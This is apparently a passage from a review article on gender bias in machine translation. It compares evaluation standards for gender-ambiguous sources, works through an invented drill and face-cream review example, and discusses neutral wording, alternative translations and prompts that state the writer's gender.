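The objection is convincing for Icelandic, but that is only one of the 11 target languages. In German, *Anwältin* is an ordinary word, so the objection doesn't explain a lower score for it. Zaranis and colleagues' results also don't depend on this dataset. It would still be better to report each language separately and leave out pairs in which one version is wrong.

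Several members of the GAMBIT+ team have since produced a benchmark that measures metrics' gender bias across occupations. Machine Translate lists it in the 2026 programme. Breaking the results down by occupation could show whether a metric always scores masculine forms higher or follows stereotypes. *FairQE* (2026) proposes using several cooperating agents to reduce gender bias in quality estimation.

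### The right translation when the source is silent

Researchers disagree about what a system should write when nothing in the source shows a person's gender. Each test builds in an answer, or avoids giving one:

| Study | What it compares the output with |
|---|---|
| GENDER1PERSON | equal numbers of masculine and feminine reviews |
| Farkas and Németh | employment statistics and a survey of how people see each job |
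| *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* | no standard, only the shares of masculine and feminine forms |
| GAMBIT+ | equal metric scores for the two versions |

Whether a system looks biased can depend on the standard used. Suppose women hold 70% of the jobs in an occupation, people in a survey expect a woman 85% of the time, and a system uses the feminine in 90% of its translations. The system is 40 percentage points from an even split, 20 from the employment statistics and 5 from the survey. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues use many translations to estimate how likely a system is to choose each gender for an occupation, because a single "he" for one doctor can't prove bias.

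Many languages use masculine forms for people in general, which is the argument for a masculine default in translation. For Icelandic nouns, this is correct usage. The argument is weaker when the writer says "I". A Russian woman who reads *ya kupil* ("I bought", in the masculine) in a translation of her own review will see a mistake, even if the masculine is conventional for unknown people. Many German speakers also reject masculine nouns for mixed groups, and experiments suggest that readers tend to imagine men when they read them.

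Equal numbers seem fair but don't make individual translations more accurate. In this invented example, men wrote 80 of 100 drill reviews and 20 of 100 face cream reviews:

| How the system chooses | Gender score | Correct, drills | Correct, face cream | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 100 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| At random | about 0 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50% |
| By product | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80% |

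Choosing a gender at random makes as many mistakes as always choosing the masculine, but divides them evenly between men and women. Choosing by product makes the fewest mistakes, but it assigns the wrong gender to every woman who reviewed a drill and every man who reviewed a face cream. More data can't settle the disagreement between people who would accept the stereotype because they care mainly about accuracy and people who want to avoid reinforcing it.

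Neutral wording avoids guessing a gender where the language allows it, as with *menya eto udivilo*. But it loses detail, makes sentences awkward and, in the instructed LLMs, introduces new errors. Current tests also give neutral wording little credit. Prior Bias leaves out translations in which a program detects no gender, so a model could write neutrally most of the time and still appear strongly masculine on the rest. The gender score is a single number that doesn't count neutral reviews separately.

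A translation system can offer both masculine and feminine versions and let the user choose. Google Translate began doing this in 2018 for some short texts, including Turkish sentences like *O bir doktor*. This becomes impractical in longer texts because each additional person of unknown gender doubles the number of versions, so a letter that mentions three such people has eight. Forms like *kupil(a)* fit both versions into one sentence, but they are hard to read aloud and leave out people who are neither men nor women.

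For first-person texts, the user often knows the writer's gender and can state it in the prompt. If the prompt says "the writer is a woman", a test could then count every masculine form that refers to her as an error. Such a test would need long texts, because a model may follow the instruction in the first sentence but return to its default by the tenth.
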